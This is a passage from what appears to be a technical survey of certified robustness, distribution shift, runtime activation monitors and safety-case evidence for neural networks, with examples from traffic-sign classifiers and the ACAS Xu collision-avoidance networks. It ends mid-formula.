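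The definition assumes that one rule from a known family correctly labels both training and deployment inputs. For simple threshold rules, this assumption excludes the alternating points. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that the two kinds of learner are equally hard to build when the training distribution can be anything. They start with a learner that accepts or rejects whole sets and use it to build one that can abstain. To do this, they repeatedly divide the input space until, in each region, either the learner accepts or nearly all the inputs come from a single source, training or deployment. The new learner abstains only in regions where nearly all the inputs come from deployment.

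The equivalence implies that, even when the true rule is linear, an efficient learner of either kind would solve a problem in learning theory that has been open for decades. Efficient methods therefore need assumptions about the training distribution or some other source of information.

Klivans and colleagues use label queries. Before seeing any deployment inputs, the learner chooses inputs and asks for their correct labels. Suppose the true rule is the sign of w · x, where w and all inputs have length 1. With enough queries, the learner can find an estimate v within 0.1 of w. For any input x, v · x then differs from w · x by at most 0.1. If the learner answers only when v · x is at least 0.2 in absolute value, its answer is always correct, wherever the input comes from. The full algorithm first transforms the data so that many inputs lie far enough from the boundary. Unlike a stability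 certificate, this method guarantees the correct label, but only if the true rule is linear.

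## Experiments with certificates and region statistics on shifted data

Experimenters have the correct labels for the shifted inputs, so they can measure what must be assumed in bounds on average error. They can check how often certified predictions are right, and whether certificates or activation patterns can be used to detect unfamiliar inputs. The results apply only to the networks and images tested.

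### Certificates as a filter for errors

Franco and colleagues tested a system that accepts a prediction only if a verifier certifies it at a chosen radius, a check that needs no labels during operation. They trained four small networks, with 210 to 4,852 units, to recognize ten types of German traffic sign. Their verifier, GPUPoly, uses bound propagation and is incomplete, so some of the predictions it failed to certify may have been stable.

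On ordinary test images, requiring a small minimum radius reduced the accepted errors from about 8% of all images to 2%, and the accepted correct predictions from 90% to 80%. This requirement removed 75% of the errors and 11% of the correct predictions. The error rate among accepted predictions fell from about 8% to 2.4%.

The certificates were useful only at tiny radii. At an ℓ∞ radius of about 0.003, GPUPoly certified a correct prediction for about 75% of all images and an incorrect one for about 1%. That radius is less than one gray level, so no other 8-bit image lies within it. The certificate was useful here mainly as a sign that the image was easy to classify.

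Other evidence suggests that certification depends partly on how easy an image is. *CTBENCH* (2024), which compares methods for training certifiable networks, counted how many of six such networks a verifier could certify on each of 10,000 handwritten digits. At a radius of 0.1, the verifier could certify none of the six on 93 digits. If the networks had failed independently, the expected number of such digits would have been zero.

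An operator may not need a verifier to find the easy images, since rejecting low-confidence predictions takes much less computation. Franco and colleagues did not compare the two filters on this task.

### Distorted traffic signs

Each radius gives one trade-off between rejecting errors and keeping correct predictions. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes these trade-offs across all radii. It is the percentage of pairs of one correct and one incorrect prediction in which the correct prediction has the larger certified radius, with ties counting half.

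For example, if three correct predictions have radii of 0.010, 0.006 and 0.004 and two incorrect ones have radii of 0.005 and 0.001, the correct prediction has the larger radius in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 83. Perfect separation gives 100 and random guessing gives 50. A score below 50 means the incorrect predictions usually have the larger radii.

Franco and colleagues distorted the test signs and measured accuracy and AUC again. The table shows the results for their two convolutional networks, one of which they trained on adversarial examples with pixel changes of up to 0.01.

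| Test signs | Accuracy, adversarial training | AUC, adversarial training | Accuracy, ordinary training | AUC, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undistorted | 90.8% | 87.7 | 92.7% | 85.7 |
| Blurred | 85.7% | 82.4 | 91.7% | 79.7 |
| Rotated by up to 30° | 71.9% | 77.2 | 63.8% | 69.0 |
| Scaled to between 10% and 100% | 38.6% | 54.4 | 38.6% | 50.9 |

The filter worked worst on the scaled signs, where errors were most common. The adversarially trained network was wrong on 61% of them, and its certified radii barely helped separate wrong predictions from right ones. The certificates were still valid guarantees of stability, but stability was no longer a good sign that a prediction was correct.

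The scaling was severe, however. Shrinking the 32-pixel-wide images to a tenth of their size left about three pixels across, too few for anyone to read a sign. Local methods did better under rotation. Adversarial training on tiny pixel changes made the network 8 points more accurate than ordinary training did, and its certificates were also better at separating correct predictions from incorrect ones.

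### Images from other sources

Franco and colleagues also tested whether certificates can be used to detect images that are not traffic signs. Here the AUC is the percentage of pairs in which a traffic sign has a larger certified radius than an image of something else. They trained an eight-layer network to recognize all 43 types of sign, using four training methods. One method, outlier exposure, adds unrelated photographs to the training data and trains the network to make low-confidence predictions on them.

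The experiments included four ordinary detectors for comparison. Two use the highest class probability, one of them after small adjustments to the input and the scores. The third combines the scores into a single number called an energy, and the fourth measures how far the network's internal features are from those of the training classes.

| Training | Foreign images | AUC, certified radius | AUC, ordinary detectors |
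|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | CIFAR-10 photographs | 18.9 | 97.7 to 99.9 |
| Outlier exposure | House numbers | 34.2 | 97.3 to 97.7 |
| One-step attacks | CIFAR-10 photographs | 57.9 | 61.4 to 66.9 |
| One-step attacks | House numbers | 70.4 | 76.2 to 81.9 |
| Multi-step attacks | CIFAR-10 photographs | 55.4 | 54.1 to 73.8 |
| Multi-step attacks | House numbers | 70.3 | 80.0 to 89.0 |
| Random noise | CIFAR-10 photographs | 60.4 | 60.9 to 67.1 |
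| Random noise | House numbers | 72.0 | 81.7 to 88.2 |

For the network trained with outlier exposure, the CIFAR-10 photograph had a larger certified radius than the traffic sign in about 81% of pairs. At the radius that kept 95% of the traffic signs, GPUPoly also certified 99.3% of the photographs. An operator could reverse the rule and treat a large radius as a sign of a foreign image, but that would be worse than guessing for the other three networks.

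Franco and colleagues suggest that outlier exposure makes the network's gradients more stable on foreign images. That is plausible, because a network can be stable even where its confidence is low, as the two-input network was at (−100, 0). Detectors based on class probabilities respond to the low confidence, which a certificate does not measure.

Franco and colleagues see the low scores as confirming their theorem that certificates hold for inputs scaled up far enough. Multiplying a single image by factors of up to 10,000 was a more direct test, and the certified radius grew in proportion to the factor, as the theorem predicts. But the foreign photographs have pixel values in the normal range, and only one of the four training methods gave scores below 50. Those scores therefore point to a second problem, which can arise without scaling.

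Certificates did much better when the familiar images were MNIST digits. For a small network trained with random noise, they scored 90.2 against handwritten Japanese characters, while the ordinary detectors scored between 86.9 and 89.7. They scored 82.4 against pictures of clothing, where the best ordinary detector scored 82.7, and 84.8 against handwritten letters, where the best ordinary detector scored 91.6. Because certificates take a long time to compute, their scores come from only 1,000 test images per dataset, so small differences may be due to chance.

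The scores also depend on which collections of unfamiliar images the researchers picked. These collections are convenient because other researchers use them too, but they are not samples of what a car's camera records. An operator cannot tell from an AUC of 98 against CIFAR-10 how well a detector would pick out a Chinese traffic sign.

### Training density around an activation region

A more direct way to use the network's linear regions is to count the training examples in a new input's region. For most networks, this count is zero. Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*, found between 9,921 and 9,996 occupied regions in fully connected MNIST networks, almost one per image.

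Ji, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks*, therefore also count training examples in other regions, with less weight the more their activation patterns differ. If H units have different states in two patterns, the weight is

exp(−H² / (2ρ²)),

where ρ sets how fast the weight falls. With ρ = 2, a training example that differs in two units counts 0.61, and one that differs in six counts 0.01. For each region r, the weights give a density P(r) and a weighted average of the training errors. They then prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected value of this weighted error is at most

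weighted training error + (1/P(r)) · √(log(2/δ) / (2N)),

where N is the number of training examples. The bound is high where training examples are sparse or where the network misclassified many of them.

This bound doesn't apply to the network's actual error in region r, because the weighted error comes mostly from other regions. Ji and colleagues use the bound only to rank inputs from more to less reliable. They also compare patterns in the last ReLU layer alone to save computation.

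They trained VGG16 and ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and chose ρ and δ using only familiar images. Both networks are far larger than most in this kind of research. The table shows how many AUC points each method was behind the best one at detecting foreign images and at detecting misclassified familiar ones, averaged across networks and datasets.

| Method | Foreign images | Misclassified familiar images |
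|---|---|---|
| Training density over activation regions | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Entropy (how evenly the class probabilities are spread) | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| Highest class probability | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| Distance to clusters of training features | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| Gaussian process on the network's features | 20.4 | 15.9 |
| Separate model of how common an image is | 53.8 | 35.6 |

Training density was among the best methods, but its advantage over entropy was small and disappeared on familiar images. Its clearest success was telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs with ResNet50, where it scored 91.5 compared with 85.8 for entropy. Rejecting the least reliable inputs by either measure raised accuracy on familiar CIFAR-100 images from 70–73% to 90–92%, averaged over possible thresholds. Entropy is simpler to compute but needs class probabilities, while density also works for networks that predict a number.

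The separate image density model scored 8.4 on house numbers. It was trained on CIFAR-10, yet it rated the house number as more typical than the CIFAR-10 photograph in about 92% of pairs. Scores far below 50 are therefore not unique to certificates.

The foreign images that the activation density wrongly rated as reliable tended to look like the training classes. CIFAR-10 includes cats, dogs and trucks, and the method gave better ratings to the CIFAR-100 classes of mammals and vehicles than to most others. A classifier will still misclassify a familiar-looking animal if none of its labels is correct.

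### Monitors that store activation patterns

Runtime monitors apply the same idea as a yes-or-no check. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) run the training data through the trained network and store the resulting activation patterns. The monitor then raises a warning when a new input's pattern differs from every stored pattern in more than a chosen number of units. By adjusting that number, Cheng and colleagues could flag a significant share of misclassified test inputs with few false alarms.

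*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) tested runtime monitors on a vehicle. The best one raised false alarms on 0.62% of inputs within the intended operating conditions. It raised warnings much more often in scenes missing from the training data, such as darkness, a construction site, or ice on the track.

A small disturbance can switch a few units and trigger a warning even though the scene is familiar. The researchers therefore used symbolic reasoning, as a verifier does, to make the monitor tolerate such disturbances. This cut false alarms to 0.125%, and the monitor still detected unfamiliar scenes about as well as before. At 10 images per second, with a separate decision on each, it would raise one false alarm every 80 seconds instead of every 16. Some other monitors had no false alarms, but they raised very few warnings of any kind.

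Instead of on/off states, some monitors store which units have the highest values for each class, and others store a box containing the values seen in training, according to the survey in *Into the Unknown* (2020). *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) notes that such methods leave open which layer to monitor and what to do about inputs that produce a familiar pattern but get the wrong label. A monitor can't warn about a mistake that the network also makes on ordinary training data.

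### Explanation size and certified input sets

Wu and colleagues found that a large verified explanation, one in which VeriX+ has to keep many pixels fixed, can also be a sign that the prediction is wrong. For a fully connected MNIST network, explanations averaged 177 pixels for correct predictions and 399 for incorrect ones.

One experiment tested a digit classifier on 300 digits, 300 CIFAR-10 photographs and 300 traffic signs, with the photographs and signs cropped and converted to grayscale. Explanation size separated the digits from the photographs with an AUC of 93 and from the traffic signs with an AUC of 98. The highest class probability scored lower in both cases. In a separate test on 500 correct and 500 incorrect predictions, explanation size identified errors about as well as class probability did. A classifier that used both explanation size and class probability identified the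 errors with 82% accuracy on MNIST and 73% on traffic signs, where guessing would give about 50%.

Photographs and traffic signs look very different from digits, so this test was easier than Franco and colleagues' comparison with letters and Japanese characters. Computing an explanation also takes about 42 seconds on this network, whereas the class probability requires no extra computation.

Another weakness of treating small explanations as a sign of familiarity is that a detector would accept inputs scaled up far enough. By the theorem on scaled inputs, predictions on such inputs are stable over the whole ball, and VeriX+ returns an empty explanation, the smallest possible, for any prediction that is stable in this way.

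A verifier can also work backward from the output. Björklund, Zaitsev and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, compute sets of inputs that lead to a chosen answer. They used a network with an extra output for outliers and computed two approximations of the inputs that it accepts as familiar:

- An inner set contains only inputs that the network accepts. Any input inside it is a certified non-outlier.
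- An outer set contains every input that the network accepts. Any input outside it is a certified outlier.

Only inputs between the inner and outer sets need a separate check, because the network's behavior on all other inputs is certain. The inner set covered at least 90% of the true area and took 6.9 seconds to compute. The outer set was at most 10% too large and took 2.9 seconds.

"Certified outlier" means only that the network classifies the input as an outlier, and the network may be wrong. Unlike the other detectors, this method covers every input within the stated limits, including untested ones. But the network had only two input variables, each between −2 and 2. For traffic signs, Björklund and colleagues let only a patch of at most 6 by 6 pixels vary. Even then, on a convolutional network, they reached the target for the inner set within ten minutes in only about 70% of cases.

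### Robust models under natural shifts

Training a network to resist small worst-case changes also helps against random noise, and *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) explains that the connection can be proved. Random noise rarely points in the direction an attacker would choose. For a linear score with 3,072 inputs, it typically changes the score about 1/55 as much as the worst change of the same length. No such argument covers fog or a new camera angle, because pixel distance does not measure those changes.

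In experiments on corrupted images, robust training mostly helps. *CTBENCH* tested certifiable networks on images of digits with 15 kinds of corruption unseen in training, and measured the share of ordinary accuracy that each network kept. Certified training raised this share for most corruptions, often by a lot, but lowered it for some and failed on changes in brightness. Networks with higher certified accuracy did not reliably do better under corruption, so an operator cannot use certified accuracy to choose the one that will do best.

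The share of accuracy kept can also make a certifiable network look better than it is. On CIFAR-10, the best network certified for changes of 8/255 had an ordinary accuracy of 54%, compared with 91% for standard training. If it kept 90% of its accuracy under some corruption and the standard network kept only 70%, the standard network would still be more accurate, at 64% compared with 49%.

Among networks trained against attacks, those that resist attacks better also tend to resist corruption better. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) compared 6,466 network designs on CIFAR-10 and found a relatively high correlation between the two kinds of resistance for every type of corruption except changes in contrast. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of defenses, found that networks that resist attacks on CIFAR-10 images also tend to resist attacks on corrupted versions of those images,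 on newly collected test images and on similar images from another source. These results are encouraging for local evidence, but they concern how networks rank against each other and guarantee nothing about a particular network.

Results are less favorable for natural shifts, meaning those that researchers did not create by editing images. Better networks tend to do better on every test set, so *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) subtracts the accuracy expected from a network's ordinary accuracy and calls the remainder effective robustness. Effective robustness to edited images had little relation to effective robustness to natural shifts, with correlations from −0.26 to 0.61 across eight comparisons. The paper concludes that resisting corruptions or attacks does not in general help with natural changes of dataset.

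*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) tested 20 adversarially trained networks on ObjectNet, which shows objects rotated, against unusual backgrounds and from odd viewpoints. The networks lost more accuracy than their accuracy on ordinary photographs would predict, but this did not happen on corrupted versions of ordinary photographs. The paper's explanation is that adversarial training makes networks rely more on misleading cues such as the background, which survive corruption but are removed in ObjectNet.

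If developers know what kind of shift to expect, they can train for it directly. In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) trained a model to add realistic weather to pictures of traffic signs and used it to produce training images. Networks trained on these images were more accurate in snow and rain than adversarially trained ones. Searching for the worst weather worked best, but adding random weather did nearly as well with less computation.

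A verifier can also use a learned model of a shift, although the range it covers may be small. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that a verifier certified 76 of 100 correctly classified images against slanting of size 0.1, but only 4 at size 0.2. The verifier stopped after 20 minutes per image, so some of the other 96 may also have been stable.

Even without a shift, certified results can change from one training run to the next. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in the random seed. Their accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.06 percentage points. At a radius of 0.007, a verifier could certify an average of 54% of images, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points across the networks. A certificate for one network is therefore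 weak evidence about a retrained replacement.

Le and Cao also checked whether the networks that did best on one set of 50 images also did best on another 50. On MNIST they did, with a correlation of at least 0.97. For networks that detect frost in images of Mars, the correlation was as low as 0.31. Both sets came from the same test data, so this experiment did not involve a shift. The Mars networks differed much less from one another, so with only 50 images per set, chance may explain part of the low correlation.

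### Faithfulness of explanations on shifted data

An explanation method that learns from familiar data can miss what a network does with unfamiliar inputs. One such method learns a dictionary of directions in a layer's hidden values, then describes each input as a combination of a few of them. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that these explanations generally become less faithful when the data shifts, because the network starts to use directions that the dictionary does not contain.

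The paper also proves that the mismatch between the two sets of directions grows at most in proportion to the change in the hidden values' second moments, which measure how large the values are and how they vary together. As with the Wasserstein bound, a small shift can do only limited harm. The change in second moments is easier to monitor than the shift in that bound, because an operator can estimate second moments from deployment inputs without labels.

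An explanation can also match the network well and still mislead people about the world. *Faithful to What?* (2025) trained a network to predict California house prices using only data from the middle 80% of incomes, then fitted a single linear model to imitate it. The linear model's typical error was 0.20 higher than the network's within that range and 0.13 higher for the lowest 10% of incomes, but 0.09 lower for the highest 10%. For those highest incomes, someone who judged the linear model only by how closely it followed the network would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which to trust. The experiment used a global linear model, and a local one might behave differently.

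Faithfulness is also hard to measure. A common test removes the pixels that an explanation marks as important and checks how much the output changes. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) points out that the altered images may be unlike anything in the training data, so the test itself introduces a shift. It cites a deliberately absurd explanation method that beat leading methods on the standard measures. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, adds that the results depend on what replaces the removed pixels and how many are removed at once. When an explanation scores worse on shifted images, the cause may therefore be the explanation, the network or the replacement pixels.

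## Local evidence in safety cases

A safety case makes a claim about a system in use, so it has to connect a network's outputs to what happens in flight or on the road. This connection is easiest to study in networks with few inputs, because a verifier can check whole ranges of inputs instead of small neighborhoods around test points.

### Proofs over whole ranges of inputs

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers computed the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too large for certified aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 small ReLU networks as a possible replacement for the table, and together they take up less than 3 megabytes.

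Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation determine which network runs. That network scores five pieces of advice (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right), and the system gives the one with the lowest score.

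Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked ten properties of an early prototype with a verifier of the same name.

| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, out of time on 4 |
| Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
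| Intruder directly ahead: the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved for all |
| Consistent advice in one particular region (six properties) | 1 each | Proved for 4, counterexample for 1, out of time on 1 |

These proofs establish more than stability certificates do because engineers wrote the correct advice into the properties. One proved property is that a network always advises "strong right" when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. The proof covers every encounter in the stated range, including those nobody has simulated. On one network, Katz and colleagues also computed stability certificates around five arbitrary inputs. Three held at a radius of 0.1, while the other two held at 0.025 but failed at 0.05.

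The 41 proofs in the first row took about 110 hours in total. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic, so Katz and colleagues don't claim its results are guaranteed. The networks have since become a standard test for verifiers, and *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists 186 problems based on them.

Newer programs can bound how often a property fails. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) computes upper and lower limits on the share of inputs that violate the second property, and these limits are valid no matter when the user stops the program. But the calculation treats all inputs in the range as equally likely, which may not be true of real air traffic.

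A violation rate also does not measure how often aircraft would collide. Katz and colleagues judged the 35 counterexamples acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) defines the second property differently, so that it forbids "clear of conflict" as the preferred advice. By that definition, the sensible advice for a distant, slow intruder would count as unsafe.

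### From single outputs to whole encounters

A network's advice changes the aircraft's course, which changes the network's next inputs. Proofs about one output at a time leave out this loop. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analyzed the loop under generous assumptions: perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows all advice immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They looked for encounters in which the two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other with no vertical separation.

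They made the problem finite by rounding positions, speeds and headings before running the networks. Starting from the collisions, they computed every state that could have led there one second earlier, kept those in which a network would have given the necessary advice, and repeated the step. If this search reaches a state with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometers) apart, where encounters begin, the aircraft can collide in the rounded system.

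The search divided the possible collisions into 1.27 million groups and usually found an unsafe encounter in less than a minute. Bak and Tran then replayed these encounters with the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one case, the system's own aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the system turned it back. In another, the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. An input angle had just jumped from −180° to 180°, which are the same direction but very different numbers. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump was the cause.

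These collisions are consistent with the proofs in *Reluplex*. A network can always command a turn when an intruder is straight ahead, as one of the properties requires, and still turn too late. It can also turn the wrong way in an encounter that none of the properties describes.

Bak and Tran could prove safety only for restricted speeds. They proved that the rounded system prevents collisions when the controlled aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, which took 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases. Another proof, which took about a minute, covers the rounded system when the controlled aircraft flies at exactly 200 feet per second and the intruder at exactly 185. These proofs do not cover the original networks, which allowed a collision in a case where the controlled aircraft flew at 964 feet per second. An operator who wanted to rely on the proofs would have to build the rounding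 into the system.

In random simulations of level flight, 1.5 million encounters produced about 17 collisions on average. Even after 150 million encounters, no collision involved an own aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second, although the backward search had found one at 882. Simulation can estimate how common collisions are under a given distribution of encounters, but it easily misses rare kinds.

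### Properties that make the whole system safe

Proofs about single outputs carry over to the running system if engineers derive the properties from the physics of the whole system. Suppose a car is approaching a slower car at a relative speed v and can brake at a rate B. It can avoid a crash if the gap is greater than v²/(2B), which is 10 meters for v = 10 m/s and B = 5 m/s². If the controller makes a decision every half second, coasting shortens the gap by 5 meters before the next decision, so the network may coast only when the gap is greater than 15 meters.

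A verifier then has to prove that the network chooses a permitted acceleration in every state from which the car can still avoid a crash. Each permitted choice leads to another such state, so the car never crashes, however long the trip lasts.

In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer turned this reasoning into a general method. They start with a rule already proved safe for unlimited time, derive the condition that each network output must meet, and use a verifier to check whether the network meets it. For networks that give climb and descent advice, they proved safety in some scenarios and listed all the regions with counterexamples in others. Developers can use the list to retrain the network or decide where a backup controller should take over. The proof still assumes that the equations of motion describe the real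 aircraft.

A weaker guarantee may be enough when some risk is acceptable. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) combines a verifier's results with a probabilistic model of how aircraft move to obtain probabilistic guarantees for collision-avoidance networks.

### A backup table for the network's mistakes

When a network has few inputs, developers can also check it against its original lookup table. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) ran networks at every point of the table's grid and stored the correct advice in a smaller table wherever a network got it wrong. In operation, the system consults the smaller table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. A worse network needs more stored corrections, but the combined system gives the right advice at every grid point.

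They tested the method on simplified versions of the horizontal and vertical systems. The best designs reproduced at least 97% of the entries without the backup table. With the table included, they took up almost 1,000 times less space than the original for the horizontal system and more than 10 times less for the vertical one.

The guarantee holds only at grid points, and most real encounters fall between them. An earlier version of the method avoided this gap by using a verifier to check 304,000 boxes that filled the space between the points, but it covered only aircraft at fixed speeds with no vertical separation. Both versions define correct advice as whatever the table contains, so if the table's advice leads to a collision, the combined system will reproduce that advice. The state spaces of the full systems are up to 10,000 times larger than those of the simplified ones.

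### Estimating reliability cell by cell

Nobody can check every possible camera image. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, instead estimate the probability that a classifier gets its next input wrong. They divide the input space into small cells and calculate

failure rate = Σ pᵢ · eᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i and eᵢ is the model's error rate there. The values pᵢ represent the operational profile.

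Suppose three cells have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and error rates 0, 0.01 and 0.2. The failure rate is 0.002 + 0.02 = 0.022. A plain average of the error rates would be 0.07, because it gives the rarely visited third cell as much weight as the first.

To estimate pᵢ, Dong and colleagues fit a smooth probability density to the collected data. To estimate eᵢ, they run the model on random points in the cell and compare its answers with the cell's correct label. If all the data in the cell have the same label, they use that label. If the labels differ, they count the whole cell as an error. If the cell contains no data, they use the label the model itself gives most often there.

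The method rests on seven assumptions:

1. Inputs with different correct labels are always at least some minimum distance apart, and the collected data are enough to estimate that distance.
2. The collected data are a representative sample of the operational profile.
3. All inputs in a cell smaller than the minimum distance have the same correct label.
4. The model does better than random guessing in every cell.
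5. Inputs are spread uniformly within each cell.
6. The estimates of the pᵢ and eᵢ are independent of one another.
7. When there are too many cells to test them all, the choice of cells is the main source of uncertainty, and errors in the individual estimates are negligible.

The first and third assumptions provide the correct labels, which a stability certificate cannot supply. These assumptions fail if two classes touch, but a finite dataset will still show a gap between the classes, and collecting more data can only shrink it. Dong and colleagues suggest monitoring the estimated distance during operation and redrawing the cells if it changes.

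Developers often violate the second assumption on purpose by collecting equal numbers of examples for each class. They can correct for this with unlabeled data from the system's use, which is much cheaper than labeled data. The fifth assumption is doubtful for images because spreading inputs uniformly over a cell adds independent noise to every pixel, whereas a change in lighting alters many pixels together.

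Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the fourth assumption is strong. It fails wherever the model is systematically wrong, and finding those places matters most for a safety case.

### The two-dimensional example

The paper's main example is a set of points in a square, each with one of two labels, which might stand for red and green traffic lights. Dong and colleagues divided the square into 62,500 cells (250 × 250) and estimated the model's failure rate at 0.0049. Its error rate on test data was 0.018, almost four times as high.

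They take the low error rate in the average cell as a sign that the model is robust. But if the data represent the operational profile, as the second assumption requires, the test error and the failure rate measure the same thing. A failure rate of 0.0049 would produce about 5 errors in 1,000 test points, but a test error of 0.018 means 18. Unless the test set was very small, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

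The way the method labels empty cells could explain the difference. Suppose all points in the square are equally likely, the correct label changes at x = 0.50, and the model changes its answer at x = 0.52. The model is wrong on 2% of inputs. Each cell is 0.004 wide, so the strip between the two boundaries contains five columns of cells. If those cells are empty, the method labels them with the model's own wrong answer and finds no errors there. It can find errors only in a column that the model's boundary cuts through, which adds at most 0.2% to the estimated error rate. A labeled point in the strip would correct the label of the cell containing it, but not of any other cell.

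Results for two other artificial datasets fit this explanation.

| Data | Test error | Estimated failure rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 8.0% | 0.83% | 9.7 |
| Main example | 1.8% | 0.49% | 3.7 |
| Dense | 0.79% | 0.52% | 1.5 |

The gap is largest for the sparse data, where more cells are likely to be empty, and smallest for the dense data. This isn't proof, because the datasets also differ in other ways. Having people label a random sample of the empty cells would be a direct test.

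### The reported upper bounds

Dong and colleagues also give an upper bound on each failure rate, with a stated confidence of 97.5%. Their formula is

upper bound = estimate + 1.96 · √variance.

For the main example, the paper lists an estimate of 0.004891, a variance of 0.000004 and an upper bound of 0.004899. The formula gives an upper bound of 0.0088. The reported bound matches the estimate plus 1.96 times the variance, rather than 1.96 times its square root. The other two datasets show the same mismatch. The paper reports 0.0083 for the sparse data and 0.0053 for the dense data, while the formula gives 0.0156 and 0.0080. The same numbers appear in an earlier version of the work, *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021).

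Either the bounds are too low, or the column labeled "variance" contains standard deviations. A rough calculation favors the second explanation. If all 62,500 cells were equally likely and their error rates were as uncertain as possible, with a variance of 1/4 each, those error rates would contribute a total variance of 0.000004. Most cells probably had error rates close to zero, with variances far below 1/4.

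If the column does contain standard deviations, the bounds follow the formula but rely heavily on the sixth assumption. The density estimate uses a smoothing width of 0.2, or 50 cells, so an error in one cell's probability will usually affect its neighbors too. If the density were 5% too low all along the boundary between the classes, the failure rate would be too low by about 0.00025, but the reported bound allows for an error of only 0.000008.

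Neither version accounts for wrong labels in empty cells. Even the higher bound of 0.0088 is less than half the test error.

### Images and robots

The space of possible images has far too many cells to test, so Dong and colleagues test balls around a sample of known images. They compress each image to a short list of numbers (8 for MNIST digits and 16 for CIFAR-10 photographs) and use the compressed data to estimate how common such images are. They measure the error rate in each ball by randomly changing pixels by up to 0.3 for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10, then average the results with more weight on common images.

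| Network | Test error | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.28% | 9.7% |

The estimate is well below the test error for three networks and well above it for the fourth, so it isn't consistently conservative. The two measures also rank the CIFAR-10 networks differently. Ordinary training is better if deployment images look like the test photographs, but adversarial training is better if they contain strong pixel noise.

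The estimates also depend heavily on details of the method. Zhao and colleagues had earlier estimated a failure rate of 3.65% for an MNIST network with the same training and test error as the ordinary one in the table. That is 77 times the table's estimate. They divided the compressed data into cells and tested the 170,000 most probable cells.

None of this evidence is a certificate, though the estimates may be accurate. When Dong and colleagues ran a formal verifier on one ball for each of the four networks, it could not certify any of those balls. For three of the balls, the group's sampling method estimated error rates between 10⁻¹⁸ and 10⁻²². Such errors are too rare to observe directly, so the method multiplies a series of larger conditional probabilities, each around one in ten.

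Certificates could replace these estimates. When a proof covers only part of a cell, Dong and colleagues suggest using the certified share, but this share is usually negligible in high dimensions. A certified radius of 0.29 inside an MNIST ball of radius 0.30 covers (0.29/0.30)⁷⁸⁴ of the ball's volume, or about 3 × 10⁻¹². A cautious engineer who counted the rest as errors would get an error rate of almost 100%. Under the fifth assumption, a certificate is therefore useful only if it covers almost the whole cell.

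Dong and colleagues also applied the method to two robots. The first, a simulated underwater vehicle, had to recognize six kinds of object, including its docking cage and a pipe. Adversarial training lowered its estimated failure rate. The second, a real ground vehicle, recognized five kinds of traffic sign. Adversarial training reduced its average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, from 0.99 to 0.80. Dong and colleagues warn that such a large drop can make a system less reliable overall.

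The safety analysis for the underwater vehicle traces how a classification error could cause harm if the vehicle misidentifies an object, plans a bad route and comes too close to equipment it should protect. It also identifies safeguards, such as acoustic guidance and keeping the maximum safe distance when the classifier is uncertain. The reliability estimate covers only classification. The vehicle also has to locate each object, detect it in time and keep track of it, and those parts of the argument are left to future work.

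### The safety argument link by link

A safety case that uses local certificates needs several other kinds of evidence. Suppose engineers have certified a set of cells and people have checked the label at the center of each one. A monitor passes inputs to the model if they appear to belong to these cells, and sends the rest to a fallback, such as stopping the vehicle. Then

failure rate ≤ u + m + s · f,

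where

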